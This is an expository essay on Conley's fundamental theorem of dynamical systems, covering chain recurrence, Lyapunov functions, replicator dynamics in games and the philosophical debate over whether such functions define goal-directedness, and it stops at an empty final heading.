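# Chain recurrence and the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems as a criterion for having a goal

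## Flows, Lyapunov functions and learning in games

A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. In 1978 Charles Conley published a theorem that splits the states of a very wide class of systems into two parts. In one part the system keeps returning to where it was, up to arbitrarily small errors; in the other it runs downhill and does not return. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) proposed the name in its title, which is now often used for the result. The theorem bears on an old question in philosophy and cybernetics (the study of control and self-regulation) about what it takes for a process to have a goal. In game theory, some researchers treat Conley's recurring states as the outcome of a game whose players learn.

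### States, flows and two pendulums

The state of a system is what one must know about it now to work out what it will do next. For a pendulum that swings in a plane on a rigid rod, the state consists of the rod's angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. The angle alone is not enough, because the bob can pass through the same angle on its way up and on its way down. The state space is the set of all states. A flow is a rule that gives the system's state after any length of time from any starting state, and a trajectory is the path that one starting state traces out under the flow. Conley's theorem also requires the state space to be compact, which for a region of ordinary space means that it is finite in extent and includes its edges. The pendulum meets this condition if its energy is given an upper limit, because without a motor its energy never rises above that limit.

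Take first a pendulum without friction. *More Nonlinear Mechanics* (2020), a section of an online text on differential equations, writes its energy, up to a constant factor, as

H = ½v² − (g/L) cos θ

where θ is the angle from the hanging position, v the speed at which θ changes, g the strength of gravity and L the length of the rod. The first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height. As the bob swings, each turns into the other and H stays exactly the same. A gentle push therefore starts a swing that repeats for ever. A trajectory of this sort, which returns to its starting state after a fixed time, is a periodic orbit. A hard push sends the bob over the top and round and round, and this too is a periodic orbit, since a full turn brings the rod back to the same angle. There are also two fixed points, states that never change: the bob at rest straight down, and the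 bob balanced at rest straight up. Between swinging and whirling lies one borderline energy, at which the bob climbs towards the top ever more slowly and never gets there.

Friction adds a force against the motion. If b is the strength of the friction and m is the mass of the bob, H now changes at the rate −(b/m)v², which is negative whenever the pendulum is moving. The rate is zero at the turning point of a swing, but only for an instant, because gravity sets the bob moving again. So H falls over every stretch of time, however short, unless the pendulum is at a fixed point. As H falls, the swings shrink and the bob settles.

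Energy is here a Lyapunov function, meaning a continuous function of the state that never increases along any trajectory. The term comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Such a function can be used to determine a system's long-run behaviour without solving its equations. This is useful for the pendulum, because even the simplest frictionless case leads to elliptic integrals, which offer little intuition (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*).

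Some definitions of a Lyapunov function require only that it never increase, and energy then qualifies for both pendulums. *More Nonlinear Mechanics* requires it to strictly decrease except at isolated moments, so energy qualifies only for the pendulum with friction. No function meets this stricter definition for the frictionless pendulum, because it has periodic orbits, and any function of the state returns to its starting value after each period.

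The limit set of a trajectory is the set of states that it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. For the pendulum, this is a single fixed point if there is friction and usually the whole periodic orbit if there isn't. An attractor is a closed set of states that the flow maps onto itself and that all states in some neighbourhood of it converge to uniformly. Its basin is the set of all states that converge to it. For the pendulum with friction, the hanging position is an attractor, and its basin contains every state except the upright fixed point and the few other states that converge to that point. Without friction, the hanging position is not an attractor, because even the smallest push starts a swing that never dies away.

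An example from Tedrake shows why the word "together" in that definition matters. A state in the plane moves towards a circle and slowly around it in one direction, and the circle has a single fixed point on it. Every trajectory converges to the fixed point, except the one that stays at the circle's centre. But the attractor is the entire circle rather than the fixed point, because a state just past the fixed point has to travel all the way around before it comes back.

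### The goal criterion

A pendulum with friction almost always ends up hanging still, wherever it starts and even if someone knocks it on the way. The goal criterion generalises from cases like this. A process has a goal if some function decreases along its trajectories, and the goal consists of the states where the function stops decreasing.

The criterion is appealing because a function that falls along every trajectory looks like something the process is minimising, and minimising something is a good part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. It also avoids an old objection. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a goal lies in the future, unlike a cause, and a scientist in Newton's tradition will find it unscientific that a future state should influence the present. A Lyapunov function has a value and a slope at the present state, so no such influence is needed.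 Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, likewise argues that goals presuppose neither conscious intention nor backward causation, and interprets a goal as an attractor. He adds that the attractor must be far from equilibrium, which a pendulum at rest is not.

A Hopfield network fits the criterion so well that it is natural to speak of its goals. It is a model of memory made of many units, each either firing or silent. At each step, one unit, picked at random, takes whichever of the two values gives the whole network the lower energy. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes this process as descent on a landscape whose low points are the stored patterns, so a network that starts near a pattern retrieves it. The paper also describes spurious attractors, which are unintended fixed points that typically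 mix several patterns. Energy also falls as the network approaches these, so the criterion counts them as goals just as it does the memories.

*Coalitions of pulse-interacting dynamical units* (2014) explicitly uses the language of goals. Each unit in its model has a Lyapunov function, called its "satisfaction level", which rises at or above a minimum speed until it reaches a threshold called the "goal". (Whether the function rises or falls doesn't matter here, because a minus sign turns one into the other.) The mathematics would be the same under any other names, so the model illustrates the criterion but doesn't support it.

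Other proposals require more than a function that decreases over time. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad basin, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley meets this definition, but a satellite does not, because it stays on its new course after a small perturbation. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, treats a pendulum returning to rest as a clear case of something without a goal, so even the criterion's starting example is disputed.

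Conley's theorem raises a much more general worry. By the theorem, every flow on a compact space has a function that decreases along every trajectory outside the part of the space where the flow recurs. If having such a function were enough for having a goal, every process would seem to have one.

### An adversary in the rounding errors

Conley's notion of recurrence is broader than returning exactly to the starting state. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, explain it with a story. Alice simulates a system on a computer that makes a rounding error of at most ε at each step. Bob, a demon inside the computer with unlimited computing power, chooses each error within that limit. He wants Alice to believe that her starting state is periodic. If he can bring the simulation back to that state however small ε is, the state is chain recurrent.

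Fixed points and periodic orbits are chain recurrent because the system stays at or returns to its starting state without any nudges. Other chain recurrent states need small nudges to return exactly. Papadimitriou and Piliouras imagine two points moving at constant speeds around two circles of equal length, one √2 times as fast as the other. The pair never returns exactly to its starting position, but it comes arbitrarily close, so a single small nudge can close the gap.

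Without friction, nearly every state of the pendulum lies on a periodic orbit. At the borderline energy, the pendulum slows as it nears the top without reaching it, and a tiny nudge carries it over and down the other side, back to where it began. Every state of the frictionless pendulum is therefore chain recurrent. With friction, Bob can put back a little energy at each step, which may keep the pendulum swinging forever on a crude computer. But Alice can always use a more accurate computer, and past a certain accuracy friction drains more energy from any given swing than Bob can return. Only the two fixed points remain chain recurrent. Norton likewise stresses that a state is chain recurrent only if it can return to itself however small the errors must be. Norton adds that in continuous time the intervals between errors must not shrink to zero, or the errors could add up to behaviour quite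 unlike the original flow.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

Papadimitriou and Piliouras apply chain recurrence to games. A game here has a finite number of players, each with a finite set of options called pure strategies. A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player, and the game assigns each player a payoff for every profile of pure strategies. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each of their pure strategies. A player's payoff from a mixed profile is the average of their payoffs from the pure profiles, weighted by the probability of each. A Nash equilibrium is a profile, pure or mixed, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

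*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) uses two small games as building blocks. In each, two players choose heads or tails. In Coordination, both want to match, so the two matching profiles are pure Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both toss a fair coin. In Matching Pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. In every pure profile, one of them wants to switch, and these switches cycle through all four profiles. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin.

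If the winner in Matching Pennies gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the payoffs add up to zero in every profile, so the game is zero-sum. Coordination is a potential game, which means that there is a single function of the profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. If both players in Coordination get 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, their shared payoff is such a function.

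### The replicator equation

Players who learn change their mixed strategies as they go. The mixed profiles make up the state space, and it is compact, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 with both ends included. For two players with two strategies each it is simply a square. The learning rule supplies the flow. The rule that most of this literature studies is the replicator dynamic:

dxₛ/dt = xₛ (uₛ − ū)

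There is one such equation for every pure strategy s of every player. Here xₛ is the probability with which the player now uses s, and dxₛ/dt is its rate of change. The payoff uₛ is what the player would expect from always using s against the others' present mixed strategies, and ū is the average of the player's strategy payoffs, weighted by their present probabilities. A strategy that does better than this average gains probability in proportion to both how far its payoff exceeds the average and its current probability, so a strategy with probability zero stays at zero.

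Suppose the player who wants to match in Matching Pennies plays heads half the time, while the opponent plays heads 70% of the time. Heads then earns the first player 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, tails earns −0.4, and the player's overall average is 0. The first player's probability of heads rises at the rate 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per unit of time.

The equation comes from biology, where xₛ is the share of a type in a population and uₛ its fitness. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, trace it to John Maynard Smith's work on evolution and to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker. Computer scientists care about it because it is the limit of the multiplicative weights algorithm, a standard method of learning from repeated choices, as the learning rate goes to zero. In that algorithm a player keeps a weight for each strategy and plays each with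 probability proportional to its weight. After every round the player multiplies the weight of s by (1 + ε) raised to the power uₛ, where ε is now the learning rate. For small ε this factor is close to 1 + εuₛ, and the total of the weights grows by a factor close to 1 + εū. Dividing the first factor by the second shows that the probability of s changes by about εxₛ(uₛ − ū) in a round, which is ε times the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

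Under this rule the two small games behave much like the two pendulums. In Coordination the shared payoff rises along every trajectory that moves, so its negative is a Lyapunov function, and play settles at a fixed point. In Matching Pennies the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x and y are the two players' probabilities of heads, stays constant, as energy does in a pendulum without friction. Players who start anywhere inside the square except at its centre, the Nash equilibrium, circle the equilibrium forever and never reach it.

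Larger games can combine the two kinds of behaviour. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) considers a cycle of more than four pure profiles. Each step in the cycle is one player's switch to a better strategy, and no other improving switch leads out of the cycle. The loop that joins these profiles is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. Players who start near the loop approach it while still changing their strategies. The function from Conley's theorem decreases as they approach the loop and is constant on it.

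## Goals as states a system returns to, 1943 to 1992

The goal criterion gives a mathematical form to an idea older than Conley's theorem. From the 1940s onwards, engineers and philosophers looked for what a woodpecker hunting for grubs has in common with a torpedo homing in on a ship. Many concluded that each keeps heading for one end state from many starting points and despite interference, but critics soon pointed out that a great many other things do too.

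### Control by the margin of error

An early definition of purpose, in Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, held that an action has a purpose when it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow left expectations out. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, so that one scheme would cover animals and machines. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

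"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) denied that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel precisely so that it has no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement leads to no particular final condition. People can fire a gun at random, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has its goal built in.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. The gap between its present state and its goal, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called the margin of error, controls what it does next, and signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. A thermostat, the usual household example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor,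 1950) restates the idea by saying that the effects of the object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing.

A machine that uses feedback to follow a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way and miss the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

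When feedback works smoothly, the margin of error shrinks to zero, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction. The goal criterion keeps this shrinking but does not require feedback signals. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also requires purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for it, and the goal criterion drops this requirement too. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw, and a pendulum that has been pushed is passive for the same reason.

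### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Philosophers of biology then tried to state exactly what such systems do. The main attempts were Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), a book by R. B. Braithwaite in 1953, and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel hoped to show that scientists could in principle replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms, and he revised his argument in lectures in 1977.

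*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines two of the conditions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. With a thermostat set to 20 °C, a room reaches that temperature from 12 °C with the heating on, and from 26 °C with the heating off if it is below 20 °C outside.

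A system is persistent if it compensates for any disturbance within a certain range and stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. For example, if an open window cools a room, the thermostat turns on the heating, which brings the temperature back up. The knee-jerk reflex is not persistent. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, recounts that Nagel used the reflex against the biologist Ernst Mayr to show that a program can control a process that has no goal.

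Nagel made these ideas more formal, in an analysis that Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) reconstructs. The analysis starts with a system in some state G and the variables on which G depends. For a room at 20 °C, these include the heater's output and the rate at which heat escapes. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others kept their values. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, after any primary variation within some range, the other variables change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. The range is limited, since on a cold enough night with the window open, the room cools even with the heating at full power. Nagel therefore treated directive organisation as a matter of degree, with a system more directively organised the wider the range of variations it can compensate for.

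In the language of flows, plasticity and persistence come close to the definition of an attractor. A plastic system has a basin larger than the goal. If a disturbance moves the state and then stops, the system recovers as long as the new state is still in the basin. The definition fits lasting disturbances less well. An open window changes how the room cools as well as its current temperature, and the thermostat compensates for both.

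Nagel also required independence, a condition with roots in Sommerhoff's work. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. If someone disconnects the thermostat, the heater can run at full power or not at all whether the room is at 10 °C or 30 °C, because only the wiring makes the heater depend on the temperature. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, which keeps an engine's speed steady by using spinning arms to control the steam entering it. When disconnected from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. A pendulum fails this condition because the laws of motion fix the force that pulls the bob back at each angle, so the force at 30° is always half the force at 90°.

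### The equilibrium problem

Plasticity and persistence alone are too broad a criterion for having a goal, because systems that merely tend towards equilibrium can meet it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. The pendulum with friction is plastic because it settles from almost any start, and persistent because it settles again after a gust of wind. The same is true of a marble in a bowl. Yet Bedau thinks nobody would call either goal-directed. He contrasts them with the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. That system has a goal, although it too maintains an equilibrium.

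Bedau also lists the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum among these equilibrium states. This example works less well, because after a push the pendulum keeps its new swing instead of returning to the old one, so its behaviour is not persistent.

Critics objected that this criterion counts too many systems as goal-directed, and they needed no general theorem about flows to show it. Taylor had already used the pendulum as an example in 1950, as Tugby notes, and Nagel discussed it in 1961. In his 1977 lectures, a year before Conley published his theorem, Nagel conceded that without a further condition the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would therefore be "superfluous". He had also seen that the problem is not limited to systems that come to rest. According to Suppes, Nagel pointed out that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language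 by using extremal principles, which describe a system as minimising or maximising some quantity.

One response is to accept the result. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to do so in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, since their examples of goal-directed things include a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, a marble in a bowl can have a little of it and a homing missile a great deal. This reduces the conflict with common sense, but Bedau also objects that a faulty system is often plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. A thermostat jammed at 35 °C would then have 35 °C as its goal, and nothing in its behaviour would show that it was broken.

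Another response is to make goals depend on the observer. Nagel wondered whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis, because physicists before Newton had thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Bedau considers the view that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. He rejects it because undiscovered forms of life have goals that interest nobody, and because caring where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

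### Why more complicated pendulums don't help

Most defenders of the approach preferred to add a condition. Nagel's condition, which was meant to exclude the pendulum, requires certain variables to be independent. It is unclear which variables these are, and Bedau tries several readings.

If a system must be governed by at least two independent variables to have a goal, a simple pendulum does not qualify, as it should not. But a pendulum does qualify if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or if the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so that gravity varies with its height. Bedau finds it absurd that such a change should give a pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums also qualify, since air resistance and other independent factors affect them.

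Temperature and height do nothing to bring the bob back, so a criterion that required two independent restoring forces would exclude them. It would admit the kidneys and muscles, but also gravity and a magnet placed under a steel bob, and a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal either. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.

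Requiring the forces that deflect a system to be independent of those that restore it would exclude every pendulum discussed so far. It would also exclude nearly everything with a goal, because in a persistent system the restoring forces match the deflecting ones. Nagel answered by making an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. Dismantling a Watt governor destroys the match, so the match does not come from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replied that shattering the bowl also destroys the match for the marble.

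The last proposal, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal link between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with the example of a pendulum on a rubber band in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet beneath it, and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature and so the length of the band. These links are very indirect, but the pendulum still seems to have no goal.

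All these cases rely on the same intuition about pendulums, so they do not show that every condition of this kind must fail. The most obvious condition they leave open is negative feedback. Tugby holds that pendulums and marbles clearly lack it, because a feedback mechanism has something like a sensor and a loop that returns output as input. Bedau discusses such internal conditions only in a note, where he asserts that analogous conclusions apply. Whether a pendulum has feedback depends largely on what counts as a signal, since the force on it also varies with its distance from its resting position. One could also require a system to correct lasting disturbances. A pendulum would fail this test because it hangs at an angle in a steady wind. But a bucket of ice water would pass, since it stays at 0 °C in a warm room until the ice has melted.

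### Bedau's value account

Bedau concludes that the search for a more complicated mechanism was a mistake. He argues that an equilibrium system lacks a goal when its behaviour is of no value for anything. A woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling in a bowl need not benefit anyone. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and allows that the condition may be met if someone merely believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable.

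Bedau's main argument is a thought experiment about a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves exactly as a loose marble in a bowl would, but it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. If this is right, no fact about the flow alone can settle whether something has a goal, because the two marbles can have the same flow and the same Lyapunov function. Bedau denies that the complexity of the surrounding creature makes the difference, since a solar system is also complex and can contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal.

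The example is less decisive than it looks, because the creature already has goals apart from its marble. The organ may have a function because it contributes to those goals, but that would not explain why the creature has them. Bedau answers that creatures have interests of their own. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, regardless of what anyone thinks. Nothing is good or bad for a vortex in a draining bath, even though it also needs water to continue.

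Some critics object that tying goals to values brings into nature something that scientists do not find there. If values are only feelings that observers project onto the world, the theory seems to remove goals from nature. Bedau replies that his theory only links the two, so someone who regards value as projected can say the same of goals. This concedes a good deal, since he had criticized the appeal to human interest for making goals depend on the existence of humans. His other replies are stronger. The value in question is welfare rather than justice or moral rightness, and a botanist can seemingly find out whether a plant is flourishing. Philosophers have also come to doubt that facts and values are so sharply separate.

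Bedau's account also raises a worry about circularity, because he explains ends by what is good, while Aristotle and many later philosophers explained what is good for a thing by its natural end. Bedau points out that the circle arises only for someone who holds both theories, and argues that even then each could be informative, as part of a set of concepts that people understand together. Tugby's *Teleology* leaves the matter of value aside because it depends on unsettled questions in ethics.

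A case from Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor, which Tugby recounts, challenges Bedau's condition more directly. A weapon might pursue people its designers never meant it to harm, changing course when they moved and getting round obstacles. Its pursuit need not be of value to anyone, and nobody intended it, yet it is hard to deny that the weapon is directed at the people it pursues.

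## Conley's theorem and how its function is built, 1972 to 1995

Conley's theorem covers every flow on a compact space, whereas the pendulums and marbles in the dispute over Nagel's conditions are single systems that each needed a separate argument. The theorem also came from a different line of work. In the 1960s Conley studied celestial mechanics and advised NASA. His former student McGehee recalls in *Charles C. Conley, 1933-1984* (1988) that Conley wanted "crude" methods for finding the large-scale behaviour of dynamical systems, meaning methods that depend on which states lie near which others and not on exact sizes or speeds.

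Conley also had a practical reason. In the preface to his 1978 book, which Norton quotes, he writes that differential equations model the planets very accurately, but that for an animal population people may see only a rough relation between the obvious variables and their rates of change. He wanted to study such rough questions "in rough terms", and chain recurrence makes this possible by allowing small errors along a trajectory.

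Conley proved the theorem in a technical report for IBM dated 17 July 1972. McGehee asked him several times why he did not publish it, and Conley always answered that it would go into his "notes". After a series of lectures in Boulder, Colorado, in 1976, the notes became the 1978 book. Moeckel points out in *Some comments on 'The gradient structure of a flow'* (1988) that the book states the theorem but the proof is in the report. The report, *The gradient structure of a flow* (Conley, 1988), came out in a journal four years after Conley's death.

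### Chains

Write φ(x, t) for the state that the flow reaches from x after time t, and d for the distance between two states. Choose a largest permitted jump ε and a shortest permitted time T, both greater than zero. An (ε, T)-chain from x to y is a list of states x₀ = x, x₁, …, xₙ = y, with n at least 1, and a list of times t₁, …, tₙ, each at least T, such that

d(φ(xᵢ₋₁, tᵢ), xᵢ) < ε for every i from 1 to n.

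One follows the flow for at least time T, jumps by less than ε, and repeats this until reaching y.

Norton requires at least time T between errors. Without this minimum, a state that drifts to the right at speed 1 could jump back by ε/2 after every ε/2 units of time and keep returning to its starting point.

A state x is chain recurrent if, for every ε and T, there is an (ε, T)-chain from x to itself. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if, for every ε and T, there are (ε, T)-chains from each to the other. Conley proved that the chain components of a flow are the connected pieces of its chain recurrent set. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman add in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (2026) that on a compact space this set is never empty and does not depend on the choice of distance.

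### Two maps of the circle

Time can also advance in whole steps. A map f then gives the next state from the present one, and a chain alternates single steps of f with jumps smaller than ε. Norton illustrates chain recurrence with two maps of the circle:

f(θ) = θ + α cos²θ  and  f(θ) = θ + α cos θ

Here θ is the angle measured anticlockwise from the rightmost point of the circle, and α is a constant between 0 and ½. Both maps fix only the top of the circle (θ = π/2) and the bottom (θ = −π/2), because the cosine is zero only at those points.

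Under the first map, every state except the fixed points at the top and bottom of the circle moves anticlockwise, because cos²θ is positive everywhere else. States on the right half move up towards the top, and states on the left half move down towards the bottom. The map alone never takes a state past a fixed point, but it brings the state arbitrarily close to one, and a tiny jump can then carry it to the other side. From there the map takes it towards the next fixed point, where a second tiny jump lets it complete the circle. Every point is therefore chain recurrent, and the whole circle is a single chain component.

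Under the second map states climb on both sides, because cos θ is positive on the right and negative on the left. With α = 0.4, one step moves the state θ = 0 to 0.4, and a jump smaller than 0.2 leaves it above 0.2, in the arc that runs over the top from 0.2 to the matching point on the left, π − 0.2. The next step moves both ends of this arc upwards by 0.4 × cos 0.2, or about 0.39, and every other state in the arc lands between them, so a jump smaller than 0.39 cannot leave the arc. Once ε is below 0.2, therefore, no chain leads from θ = 0 back to itself. The same argument, with a suitable arc, works for every state except the two fixed points, so only these are chain recurrent. They form separate components, because a small jump off the bottom starts a climb to the top, but no chain with small enough jumps leads back down.

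The two formulas differ only by a square, and in both systems every trajectory converges to a fixed point. Looking only at where single trajectories end up would therefore miss the difference between the systems.

### What the theorem states

For every flow on a compact metric space (a compact space with a distance) there is a complete Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function g that gives each state a number, such that:

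1. g falls strictly along the trajectory of every state outside the chain recurrent set;
2. two chain recurrent states have the same value of g if they lie in the same chain component, and different values if they do not;
3. the values of g on the chain recurrent set form a compact set that contains no interval.

The third condition ensures that between the values of any two chain components there is a number c that g never takes on the chain recurrent set. From any state where g equals c, g must therefore decrease at once. A trajectory that has passed below c cannot return above it, even if sufficiently small jumps are allowed.

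For the pendulum with friction, energy meets all three conditions, since the two fixed points have different energies and energy falls along every other trajectory. If a connected system is chain recurrent everywhere, as the frictionless pendulum is, the function is constant.

Conley also stated the result another way. Shrinking each chain component to a single point turns the flow into a new flow, its "gradient part". The only recurrence left is at fixed points, and a single function decreases along all other paths. He showed that the gradient part is unique in a strong sense, because any other simplification of the flow that has only isolated points of recurrence is also a simplification of the gradient part. The gradient part keeps no information about what the system does inside a chain component, whether it rests, circles or behaves chaotically.

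### Attractors decide which states recur

The proof begins with attractors, each of which has a dual repeller. The dual repeller A* of an attractor A is the set of states that do not converge to A. Conley showed that A* is an attractor of the same flow run backwards. A state in neither set therefore approaches A* as time runs backwards and A as time runs forwards. In the second circle map, for example, the top is an attractor and the bottom is its dual repeller. The first map's only attractor is the entire circle, because states move out past the far end of any smaller arc around a fixed point.

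A system can have infinitely many attractors, but they can always be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, gives a short argument. A compact metric space has a countable collection of small open sets whose unions give every open set, just as unions of intervals with rational endpoints give every open set on the line. Each attractor A lies in an open region U that the flow carries into itself and shrinks down onto A. Because A is compact, finitely many sets from the collection cover it while staying inside U. The flow shrinks their union onto A too, so these sets are enough to identify A. A countable collection has only countably many finite subsets, so there are at most countably many attractors.

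The central step of the proof is a formula for the chain recurrent set R:

R = the intersection of A ∪ A* over all attractors A

So a state is chain recurrent if and only if, for every attractor, it lies either in the attractor or in its dual repeller.

One direction of the proof works like the arc on the circle. If a state lies in neither A nor A*, its trajectory enters ever smaller regions around A, and a chain can leave one of these regions only by making a jump of at least some fixed size. If ε is smaller than that size, no ε-chain from the state can return to it.

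For the other direction, take a state x that is not chain recurrent. Then for some ε and T, no (ε, T)-chain leads from x back to x. Let V be the set of states that (ε, T)-chains from x can reach. If y is in V, a chain from x to y can continue by following the flow for time T or longer and then jumping by less than ε, so V contains every state within ε of where the flow takes y after that time. The flow therefore carries V and its edge strictly inside V, and V shrinks onto some attractor A. Since x is not in V, it is not in A. A chain may follow the flow without jumping, so the trajectory of x enters V and converges to A. Therefore x is not in A* either, as the formula requires.

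Using the same set V, one can show that two chain recurrent states lie in different chain components if and only if some attractor contains one and its dual repeller contains the other.

According to Moeckel, the definition of a neighbourhood of an attractor in Conley's original text and the lemma that follows it "do not quite work as they stand", as Conley himself noted in the margins of some copies. Moeckel gives a better definition, and the theorems about attractors still hold.

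### From a distance to a function that always falls

The next task is to find, for a single attractor A, a continuous function that is 0 on A, 1 on A* and strictly falling in between. Bernardi and colleagues set out the construction for flows. It starts from the distance ratio

ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A*))

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. The ratio has the right values on A and A*, but it need not fall in between, because a trajectory may swing away from A before it settles there. To remove these rises, replace the ratio at x by the largest value that it will ever have from now on:

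k(x) = the supremum of ℓ(φ(x, t)) over all times t ≥ 0

As time passes, fewer future moments remain to take the supremum over, so k can never rise.

Proving that k is continuous is harder, and the proof uses the requirement, in the definition of an attractor, that nearby states converge to it together. Suppose x lies outside A and A*. After some common length of time, all states close to x are so near A that the rest of their trajectories cannot affect the supremum. The supremum then depends only on a finite stretch of time, during which trajectories that start close together stay close together.

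Tedrake's example of the circle with one fixed point shows why the word "together" is needed. If the fixed point alone were the attractor and the centre of the circle were its dual repeller, k would be 0 at the fixed point. But a state that starts just past the fixed point travels all the way around the circle. On the far side it is two radii from the fixed point and one radius from the centre, so its ratio there is ⅔. k would therefore be at least ⅔ however close to the fixed point the state started, which would make k discontinuous there.

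The supremum can still stay level for a while, when a trajectory has a peak of the ratio ahead of it. A weighted average over the future removes these level stretches:

h(x) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ˢ k(φ(x, s)) ds

Outside A and A*, the function h falls strictly along every trajectory. If h did not fall over some length of time, k would have the same value at the start and end of every later interval of that length. Since k never rises, it would then be constant forever, which is impossible because k starts above zero and tends to zero as the trajectory approaches A.

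For maps, Franks uses the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for the present step and those that follow. Suppose the distance ratio along a trajectory is 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and halves at every step after that. The three functions then take these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Supremum from now on | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
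| Weighted average | 0.504 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The ratio rises between steps 1 and 2, the supremum is level there, and the average falls throughout.

In the 1972 report, Conley used the supremum but not the average. He argued instead that an arbitrarily small change can turn any Lyapunov function into a strictly falling one. This proves that a strictly falling function exists but doesn't give a formula for it.

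Even with the formula, calculating h requires already knowing A, A* and the entire future trajectory, whereas a pendulum's energy can be calculated from its present angle and speed. The construction proves that a falling function exists for every flow, but it does not help predict what the flow will do.

### A base-3 code

Now number the attractors A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and let hₙ be the function for Aₙ. The complete Lyapunov function is the sum

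u(x) = h₁(x)/3 + h₂(x)/9 + h₃(x)/27 + …

The weights shrink so quickly that the sum is continuous. By the formula for R, a state that is not chain recurrent lies outside both Aₙ and Aₙ* for some n. The term for that n strictly decreases and no other term increases, so u decreases.

On the chain recurrent set, every hₙ is either 0 or 1, so the nth digit of u after the point in base 3 is 0 if the state lies in Aₙ and 1 if it lies in the dual repeller. The digits of u therefore determine which of these attractors contain the state. Two states in the same component have the same digits, because no attractor separates them, while states in different components differ in at least one digit.

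Base 3 matters because in base 2, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two components with these codes would get the same value. In base 3, different strings of 0s and 1s always give different numbers. Razvan (2000), in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, uses the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These are enough to prove his result, that the function decreases along orbits outside the chain recurrent set, but they don't always give different components different values. Norton and Franks double every term, so that the base 3 digits are 0 and 2. The values on the chain recurrent set then all lie in the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after one removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The Cantor set contains no interval, which gives the third condition of the theorem.

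### Two end states without a ranking

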